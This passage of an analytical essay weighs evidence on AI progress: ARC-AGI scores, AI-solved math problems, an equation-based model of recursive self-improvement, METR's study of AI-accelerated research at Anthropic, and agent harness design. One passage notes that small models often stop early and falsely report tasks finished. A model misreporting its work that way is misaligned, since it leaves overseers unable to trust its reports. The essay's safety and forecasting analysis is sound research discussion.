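The scores for the two newer tests come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and they have risen quickly. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03% a year earlier. On ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% after the test came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the games with its reasoning preserved and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

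ARC Prize also looked at how GPT-6 Astra played and found that it wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. These notes are close to the explicit world model that critics said language models lacked.

The scores are less convincing as evidence of general intelligence. The ARC-AGI-1 result in the table comes from Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). The model has only 75 million parameters and learned from ARC puzzles alone, in about four hours on a single chip. It can't do anything else, and it solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. So a high score on one version can come from training closely fitted to the puzzles. Laboratories can also fit their training to games once they know what a test looks like.

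Supporters of symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and programs, also take encouragement from the ARC results. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the best neural system from the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53%. However, four other teams passed 85% in the same year's contest.

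Chollet was right that pretraining alone would struggle with these puzzles. Progress came with reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better memory, though ARC Prize (2025) still maintained in December 2025 that AGI needed new ideas. But if those additions to pretraining count as scaling or application engineering, the puzzles no longer show that either route cannot lead to transformative AI.

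### Open problems in mathematics

A remaining objection is that models can solve puzzles people have designed but can't invent anything. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a very dense net. He argues that more data makes the mesh finer but always leaves holes, because the model can only recombine what it has stored. Cao's company combines language models with symbolic reasoning, and says its system proposed a strong, flexible and light material with layers like a butterfly's wing. The writer and editor at the publication Transformer then got a similar proposal from an ordinary Claude model. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, which shows how hard it is to tell whether an idea is new.

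It is much easier to tell whether a result is new in mathematics, because an open problem is one that nobody is known to have solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. Some of the recent solutions came from AI alone and others from people with heavy AI assistance. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, on 20 November.

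djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This does not support the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can search for without any deep idea.

The count is good evidence because djbinder fixed the list by a general rule, whereas a laboratory can choose which successes to announce. For example, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports of OpenAI's October release that the company solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its agents, or 9%, but didn't publish which ones they failed to solve. Solving 9% of open problems is still remarkable. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) adds that most of the solutions came from a single prompt and that the model used about three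 hours of compute on average for each.

The results look very different with a smaller budget and a harder list of problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 interesting and difficult problems from 652 that were still open in August. They gave each AI $300 per problem and accepted only computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). OpenAI used an unreleased model on a much broader set, so this result doesn't contradict the other figures. But it does mean that customers can't yet buy access to an AI that reliably solves open problems.

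Language models can produce something new, at least if a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for over a century counts as new. Even if every step recombines known ideas, the same could be said of much human mathematics. The results are a weaker guide to how models will do on work where answers are hard to check and mistakes do more harm than wasting compute. A hospital or a law firm couldn't tolerate failure on nine problems out of ten, as OpenAI could.

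Checking results is a constraint even in mathematics. Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solutions came with code that lets a computer verify them, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers without such code. In laboratory science, checking means doing the experiment. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that AI will have more trouble in fields that depend on observation than in those that rely on deduction. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without finding a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure on such a hard problem proves little, but the general argument is sound, because more reasoning can't reveal which of two consistent theories describes the world.

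Choosing the problem may also be harder than solving it. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026), a mathematician gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors first had to see that this might be possible and ask the right question. The mathematician believes current AI couldn't have done so alone, though nobody has tested this. ARC Prize plans to test a similar ability with ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, which will require systems to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

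### One or two missing ideas

The critics disagree about how much has to change. Hassabis sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are missing, which leaves about even odds that existing techniques will be enough with ordinary improvements. Sutskever describes a return to an "age of research" like the years from 2012 to 2020, when researchers tried many approaches before the field settled on scaling one. LeCun wants to replace the basic design.

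If the missing ideas can be added to language models, existing AI labs are well placed to find them. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new designs. Such an idea would count as algorithmic progress, so the version of the scaling claim that includes better algorithms would still hold.

The start-ups are betting that they can find something the laboratories will miss or find hard to adopt. David Silver, who led DeepMind's RL research, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience, with no human data. His example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and beat the best existing chess program. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because chess has exact rules and a clear winner, but most jobs have no comparable simulator. The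 start-ups also have little money by the standards of the field, as $1 billion would cover about nine days of Anthropic's spending on compute at its recent rate.

Even a simple idea can take a long time to work. Patel observes that training a model on problems with checkable answers seems obvious in hindsight, yet OpenAI released its first reasoning model a year and a half after GPT-4. The *AI 2027* writer who replied to him expects such delays to shrink because AI will speed up research, producing ideas sooner that might otherwise have arrived in the 2030s. That would require models to discover an ability they lack. The results in mathematics make this more believable than it was in 2025, but researchers can judge a new way of learning only by training models with it, which takes far more time and compute than checking a proof.

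## Whether better models will build better models

AI systems already write code, run experiments and suggest ideas at the laboratories that build them. In the self-improvement loop, each better model speeds up work on the next. But if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than models' ability to find them, progress slows even when AI does all the research.

### The simplest model of the loop

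Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for research, which also works for AI software:

$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$

A is the level of the software, and doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much useful work. R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is the return to effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, the team adds the same amount every year, so if raising A from 1 to 2 takes a year, raising it from 2 to 4 takes two.

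As long as people do the research, R depends mostly on hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Apart from a change in the constant, the equation becomes

$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$

The percentage growth rate is now $cA^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises with A if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. If β = 1 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take the following times:

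| Return to effort (λ) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | Just under 3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | About 15 years |

With λ = 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that A becomes infinite in just under four years. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must have stopped being true by then. With λ = 0.7, progress never stops, but the tenth doubling alone takes more than three years.

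The return can exceed 1 even though people who join a project usually get in each other's way to some extent. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on how λ compares with β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, progress still accelerates, and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last.

Nobody can observe λ and β directly. Davidson describes a common way to estimate what matters about them, using a single number:

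$r=\frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$

In the equation above, steady progress requires λ times the growth rate of R to equal β times the growth rate of A. So r equals λ/β, and the loop accelerates when r is above 1.

Suppose that research inputs grow fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute does. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, r is ln 6 / ln 4, or 1.29, and the loop accelerates. With the older estimate of threefold a year, r is 0.79 and the loop slows. The exact values mean little, because the spending figure comes from one company and the efficiency figures from the whole industry. Published estimates of algorithmic progress are too imprecise to show whether r is above or below 1 for AI research.

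### When experiments need compute

The calculation so far treats research as something researchers can do by thinking. They also need chips for experiments, and a laboratory can't conjure up more chips by improving its software. Greenblatt's formula for software progress suggests a way to include them:

$R=L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$

Here L is research labour and K is compute for experiments. If AI labour grows with A while K stays fixed, R grows only as $A^{0.55}$, and the effective return falls from 1.2 to 1.2 × 0.55, or 0.66. Progress in the table's accelerating case then slows down, with each doubling taking 1.27 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take about 18 years instead of three.

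Even this formula is generous, because it lets unlimited thinking make up for any shortage of chips. If researchers mostly can't do that, a better choice is

$R=\left(\frac{0.55}{L}+\frac{0.45}{K}\right)^{-1}$

with L and K both equal to 1 at the start. An infinite supply of AI researchers would then raise R to 1/0.45, about 2.2 times its original level, and no further. The laboratory would get a burst of progress and then have to wait for more chips.

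The usual reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability, so K in effect grows along with A. This reply is good for experiments that work at small scale but weaker for methods that help only in large training runs, because researchers must test those at close to full size. The true effect of a compute shortage is probably somewhere between what the first formula gives and zero. Narrowing this wide range requires data from inside a laboratory.

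### METR's study of Anthropic

The best such data comes from Anthropic. METR staff examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on pretraining, RL and compute, and they interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the study at length, they also saw how much Anthropic spent on running agents and which research contributions AI had made autonomously.

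METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A rough check with the published scores gives a similar answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026, a gain of 20 points a year. Over the next five months Anthropic's best score rose by another 16.4 points, or 39 a year. But the latest scores are for unreleased models. Companies finish models some time before releasing them, so comparing these models' dates with the release dates of earlier ones makes the recent rise look steeper.

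Unreleased models also affect METR's estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a 1.7-times speed-up with Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of the newer models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. An outsider who looked only at released models could reasonably have missed much of the acceleration.

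The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can check. METR says it is less certain how far the speed-up extends to broader, vaguer work. It says the figure might also be too high because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and because causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks. The figure might instead be too low, since some growth rates have recently risen further and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

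The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its general conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted material. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, which METR itself regrets.

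There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and free use of them. Its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reports that METR found fault with its host, Anthropic, whose public risk report from August understated how much the company's research was speeding up.

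That report mattered because Anthropic has committed to a threshold for stronger safeguards. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the study, thinks it has.

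### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, METR thought a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted.

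Ruling out training compute leaves compute for experiments as a possible cause. But steady growth in experiment compute would tend to produce steady progress, so it could explain an acceleration only if it had grown faster than before. METR had relevant data, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders can't tell how METR ruled out this explanation or how much weight METR still gives it.

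The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation: the speed-up is a delayed effect of RL. The timing is plausible, because laboratories began to scale up RL with checkable answers in late 2024 and building thousands of training environments takes time. The gains should also appear mainly on well-specified tasks, which are what the AECI measures. If so, Anthropic is getting a large one-off gain from a method that people invented, and the pace should fall back as that gain runs out.

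The main evidence against this is the faster fall in Anthropic's pretraining loss since April 2026. RL can't lower that loss directly, so something else must have improved too. RL could still explain a good part of the rise in AECI, especially in late 2025, when METR also suspects other causes. If RL explained nearly all of the rise, METR's 80% figure would be far too high.

Staff reports of how much AI helps them are less useful than they sound. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If all research labour became 12 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula would make progress 3.9 times as fast even with no extra compute, well above METR's range. By the same formula, labour would need to be only 3.5 times as productive to double the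 pace.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to 2026, but people can still misjudge how much time a tool saves. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in its February risk report. In the same review, METR argued that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which is roughly what METR later found.

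Code output is easier to count than productivity. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions the figure implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if output depends on code with an exponent of one third, eight times as much code gives exactly twice the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. The calculation assumes that the additional code is as good and as concise as the old code, but an engineer with agents may ask for many tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

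Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, progress might not keep accelerating. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so the loop runs down. If AI assistance triples research effort, the pace immediately rises by a factor of $3^{0.7}$, or about 2.2, and then begins to fall. A doubled pace in October 2026 is consistent with both this case and a runaway loop, which differ in what happens next. METR found no strong diminishing returns and no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it says it isn't confident in that finding.

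### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic also introduced a prototype index to measure AI's share of the research. The Anthropic R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at level 3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

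By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic built the index by sampling internal work records and messages from July 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the sample yielded about 15,000 tasks, which the company arranged into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

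Using Claude to grade Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method for comparing companies. A mistake about where level 4 begins could also move many tasks across the line at once. If Claude improved slightly at a thousand tasks just below the line, the index would jump although the research had barely changed.

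The 26% can't by itself explain a doubled pace. If AI did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The larger share in which Claude collaborates probably matters more, and staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly through assistance. If AI helps with 90% of the work, it can double the overall pace by making that part only 2.25 times as fast. But however fast that part becomes, the unassisted 10% limits the total speed-up to ten times.

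This makes extrapolating the index risky. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extends Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with perhaps nearly full automation by the end of that year. But the last few tasks may take much longer to automate than the first quarter of the tasks did. They may include choosing what to work on and deciding whether a surprising result is real. METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training without people.

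### Diminishing returns

The estimates of r above 1 may be too high, because some methods work better in larger training runs. Part of the gain measured for these methods in past data depends on growth in compute, which a laboratory improving only its software would not have.

Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In his invented example, correcting for a year's growth in compute reduces the efficiency gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Whether that matters depends on how quickly research inputs grew. If they doubled in the same year, r falls from 1.74 to 1.32 and the loop still accelerates, but if they tripled, r falls from 1.10 to 0.83 and the loop slows down instead. Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed for this correction. Until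 they do, his view that the effect is small depends on a guess about how they measure progress.

Naam's doubts about large teams of agents imply a more pessimistic value. If research output grows only as the number of agents to the power 0.1, then λ is 0.1, and with β = 1 each doubling takes 1.87 times as long as the last. Such a loop would effectively stop within a few doublings. This figure is hard to apply, however, because Naam's evidence covers only the effect of adding agents. Better software also makes each agent more capable, and ten thousand copies of a strong researcher may succeed where ten million copies of a weak one fail.

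Naam's later objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is about capability itself. He compares forecasts with data on how AI is used inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's benchmark measure of task length. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the scenario *AI 2027* would predict.

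Real research is messier than a benchmark, and evaluators tend to choose tasks that a computer can grade. Naam's data is therefore a reason to take METR's restriction to well-specified tasks seriously. The data doesn't contradict the doubled pace at Anthropic, because little or none of it comes from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. Assistants can also speed up research a lot while people still divide the work into short pieces. The data is stronger evidence against AI running whole research projects alone, which the table's faster case requires.

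### Practice that only markets can provide

AI could automate AI research completely and still be mediocre at most other things. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this would happen to an AI that improved itself inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The AI would get better at benchmarks and mistake this for getting better at everything.

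Reed observes that models become good at what they practise. Code is unusual because the internet contains millions of finished programs, whereas for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning a job from those to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, getting models to write code as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work. He thinks most of the economy is still in that position.

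More efficient learning wouldn't solve this, because an AI can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Reed has two objections to using simulation instead. First, an AI that doesn't yet understand a job can't tell whether its simulation of the job is accurate. Even in programming, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. Before a new product goes on sale, not even the customers know what they will pay for it. Reed also gives the example of *Twilight Imperium*, a twelve-hour board game. He prepares for weeks, but his plans are useless about five minutes after the game starts.

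One reply is that AI research needs very little of this information. Laboratories already have the code, the chips and a quick measure of whether a model predicts text better, so the loop could accelerate for some time without any customers. Reed can accept this, because his claim is about the step from better AI research to superhuman ability in every field. His argument doesn't address whether Anthropic's progress will keep speeding up, but it is probably the most important objection in this debate to the idea that that progress would transform the economy.

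A stronger reply is that the automated researchers could invent a system that learns quickly on the job, and then deploy it. Reed doubts that they could recognise a good learning method without testing it on varied real problems. But they could hold back whole families of tasks from training and measure how fast a new system learns them, much as ARC-AGI-3 does with games. This would be an imperfect test of learning to run a business, but it would probably separate promising methods from useless ones. Claude Fable 5.2 is skilled at robot-control tasks that Anthropic never explicitly trained it to do, which is also some evidence that abilities generalise further than Reed's account suggests.

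If Reed is even partly right, the two routes to transformative AI depend on each other more than their supporters admit. A laboratory would need engineers to deploy its models in hospitals, factories and sales offices, because the next models would learn from that work. Companies with detailed records of real work would have something valuable to sell. Reed suggests that laboratories might respond by taking over industries one at a time.

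### Whether AI research will follow mathematics

Patel used to reject the idea that AI would solve its own shortcomings. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover the algorithm for AGI, which people had sought for most of a century. He compared the plan to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume.

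By November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel had changed his mind, largely because of the results in mathematics. Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* that Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. Patel had already argued in a mid-2026 podcast episode, *Grant Sanderson*, that mathematics gives a concrete preview of what AI will do in other fields. His change of mind matters partly because he had been one of the best-known sceptics. It also matters because the results answer his old objection fairly directly, since models that still learned less efficiently than children solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations.

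The comparison works well in some ways. Much AI research produces results that a computer can measure, such as a lower loss or a faster program, so laboratories can train models on it with RL. The laboratories also have complete records of their successful and failed experiments, which no mathematics department has.

Such success in mathematics may also mean less than it seems to. Patel once suggested to Sanderson, a mathematics educator, that an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have to be AGI. Sanderson replied that it would be just another benchmark, and Patel now says Sanderson was right. They also discussed conceptual breakthroughs, which can take a century to prove their worth, and training can't reward a model for an idea that takes so long. If the next advance in AI needs a new concept on the scale of the transformer, the relevant evidence from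 mathematics is AI's record at inventing new fields, where it has done much less than in proving theorems.

The largest difference is how much compute a failed attempt uses. OpenAI's agents solved about 9% of the open problems they attempted, which was an impressive result because the failures used only run-time compute. Suppose that 9% of new training methods also work, but that each needs a test run of 10^23 FLOP. With 10^25 FLOP, researchers can run 100 tests and find nine useful methods, whether the AI proposed a hundred ideas or a million. Thinking faster wouldn't raise that number, but an AI with good enough judgement to choose experiments that succeed 27% of the time would find 27 methods, as many as one with the old success rate and three times the compute.

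## What application engineering adds to a fixed model

Most companies that use AI will never train a frontier model, so their engineers work on the harness. Researchers can measure what this work adds by changing the harness while keeping the model the same. The gains range from almost nothing to more than switching to a larger model would bring.

### One task in an agent loop

Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to check 300 supplier invoices against its orders and delivery records, and to draft a letter wherever a supplier has overcharged. A current model can easily detect that an invoice for 40 boxes doesn't match a delivery of 36, but the harness has to give it access to the records and track which invoices the model has checked. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a harness's work into six jobs: presenting observations, managing the context,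 running the loop, carrying out actions, storing results, and checking and limiting what the agent does.

The harness first gives the model a list of tools, describing what each one does and what information it needs. A well-designed search tool returns the six lines of an order and leaves out the database's other forty columns. Guo and colleagues credit an early coding agent, SWE-agent, with showing that a better interface between model and computer can substantially raise the same model's scores. The list of tools also limits the damage from mistakes. If the agent has a tool for drafting letters but none for sending them, a letter containing a false accusation stays on the company's computer until somebody reads it.

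A model's context is everything it receives in one call, and it has a maximum length. If each invoice and its records use 2,000 tokens, all 300 use 600,000, three times what a model with a limit of 200,000 can accept. So the harness saves each result to a file, removes the details from the context and keeps a short summary of the work so far. Files can also serve as memory between sessions. If the agent finds that one supplier bills in euros, it can save a note and read it next month.

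Many harnesses have the model write a plan before it does anything else, then keep the plan in the context. Without one, the agent might process fifty invoices before finding that it should have grouped them by supplier. The agent can also hand parts of the plan to subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own contexts. A subagent that handles one supplier reads only that supplier's papers and returns a summary of a few lines, so the main agent's context stays short and many subagents can work at once. But no subagent sees what the others found. If two suppliers have billed for the same delivery, only the main agent can detect it, and only if the summaries mention the delivery.

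Stored procedures, which engineers often call skills, are written instructions that the harness adds to the context when a task needs them. The wholesaler might have one for part deliveries, containing the accounts department's rule and a short program that applies it. The agent has to read the rule every time, but nobody has to teach the agent the rule by correcting its mistakes.

Finally, the harness checks the work. Ordinary code can recalculate the totals and count the results. If there are 297 results for 300 invoices, the harness sends the three missing invoice numbers back to the model and lets it try again.

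Small models especially need such checks, because they often stop early and report that they have finished. Wang and Huang (2026) built Mingbird, a harness for small open models running on an ordinary computer. When the model reports that a task is complete, Mingbird tests the files the model produced and makes it continue if they fail. Switching off five of the six checks that run at this point lowered the average score on 18 new tasks by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the task description didn't close the gap.

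Changing the whole harness made a much bigger difference. A model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three rival harnesses. In the rival harnesses, 53 of its 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although they could have continued for at least ninety minutes. But Wang and Huang were testing their own system, on Windows, against harnesses designed for large models and other operating systems. The experiment with the checks switched off is better evidence, because everything else stayed the same.

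### The arithmetic of reliability

Checks matter because small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result, its chance of completing a 50-step task is

$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$

Now suppose that a checker catches 80% of the wrong steps and gives the model one more attempt at each. Out of 1,000 steps, 20 go wrong at first. The checker catches 16 of them, the second attempt corrects nearly all of those, and about 4.3 errors remain. In symbols, if the model succeeds at a step with probability p and the checker catches a share c of the errors, the success rate per step becomes

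$p'=p+(1-p)\,c\,p$

This comes to 99.57%, and the agent now completes the whole task 81% of the time. To do as well without a checker, a model would have to make fewer than a quarter as many errors.

The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that the checker never rejects correct work, and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as a first. The last assumption is the shakiest. A model that has miscopied a number will probably get it right next time, but one that has misunderstood what a part delivery is will probably misunderstand it again. The results are quite sensitive to such details:

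| Checking | Success per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 36% |
| Catches 80% of errors, one retry | 99.57% | 81% |
| The same, but rejects 10% of correct steps | 99.37% | 73% |
| The same, without false alarms, but only half of retries succeed | 98.80% | 55% |
| Catches 30% of errors, one retry | 98.59% | 49% |

False alarms also slow the agent down. The agent repeats less than one step per task on average without them, but nearly six if the checker rejects a tenth of correct steps.

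Checking early also helps. Suppose the wholesaler has a perfect test for the finished job but no way to check the steps, so the agent must start over whenever it fails. With up to three attempts, it would have a 74% chance of success but take about 100 steps on average. With a check on every step, it would need about 51 steps and succeed more often.

Many steps have no reliable checker. A program can't tell whether a letter to a longtime supplier is tactful, or whether a market report has left out the one competitor that mattered. Engineers often ask a second model to judge such things, but this helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. If it catches 30% of the errors, as in the last row of the table, the agent still fails about half the time. Application engineering therefore helps most on tasks whose steps a company can check easily. Laboratories can use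 RL with automatic checks on largely the same tasks, so the two routes tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses.

### Keeping the model and changing the harness

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a harness could improve the answers of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to questions about what people in a story believe or want. For example, somebody moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the model has to work out where the owner will look for it. Other AI models wrote the harnesses. Each of these models could use 5% of the benchmark questions, with their answers, to develop and test its harness. The researchers then ran the finished harness on a hidden set of 3,900 questions.

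| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, harnesses it wrote itself | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all AI-written harnesses | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best AI-written harness | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, harness designed by people | 0.939 |

All 57 AI-written harnesses improved the score. The harnesses GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its score more than switching to the full-sized GPT-5.4 would have. No stronger model was involved, so the gain must have come from studying examples, testing ideas and saving the result as code that could be used thousands of times. But GPT-5.5 wrote the best harness, and models generally wrote better harnesses when they had more time to reason. Better models can therefore improve applications by designing them as well as by running inside them.

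Much of the gain came from moving work from the model to ordinary code. More than half of the harnesses contained code that worked out some answers by rule. On one of the four benchmarks, the answers depended on whether a character had seen something change, which a program could often detect from the text. A company wouldn't care whether the model or the program found the answer. But the result doesn't show that a harness can make a small model reason like a large one, and a harness with rules for one benchmark won't help with another.

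GPT-5.4-mini's score without a harness was also suspiciously low. It scored 0.412 on one set of two-choice questions, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. It probably lost marks for something besides poor reasoning, such as answering in the wrong format. Every harness enforced the format, so part of the improvement may have come simply from correcting it.

General research questions offer fewer such shortcuts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on a benchmark whose questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses and design before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. In the simplest harness, the model alternated between reasoning and using tools. In the second, the work was divided among a planner, an actor and a rater that could ask for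 revisions. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan, and a new call to the same model carried it out.

On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by as much as 28 percentage points, and Opus did worst with the simple loop. On the easier questions, the choice changed its accuracy by just 3 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst of the three harnesses on the harder questions was only 6 points. Some of that gap is probably noise, since three scores would nearly always differ somewhat even if the harnesses were equally good.

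The figures for Opus leave out runs affected by a software defect. If those runs count as failures, the 28-point gap shrinks to 14. The simple harness also used a different web tool from the other two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of the tools. Starace departed from the registered plan by switching off the models' long reasoning to save money. With long reasoning on, the models might have done more of the planning themselves.

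It is also hard to predict which harness will work. Starace had expected that writing a plan first would help most on tasks that involved reading files, but it didn't. When Wang and Huang tested individual parts of Mingbird, two parts changed how the model worked without any detectable effect on its score, and another removed some of the information it was supposed to protect. Application engineers have to test to find out what works, much as laboratories do with training methods, but each test takes far less compute.

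An earlier study cited by Starace also found a large gap in programming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a basic setup and 62.2% with a much better one. Some of that difference may have come from extra run-time compute, because more elaborate setups often make more attempts.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

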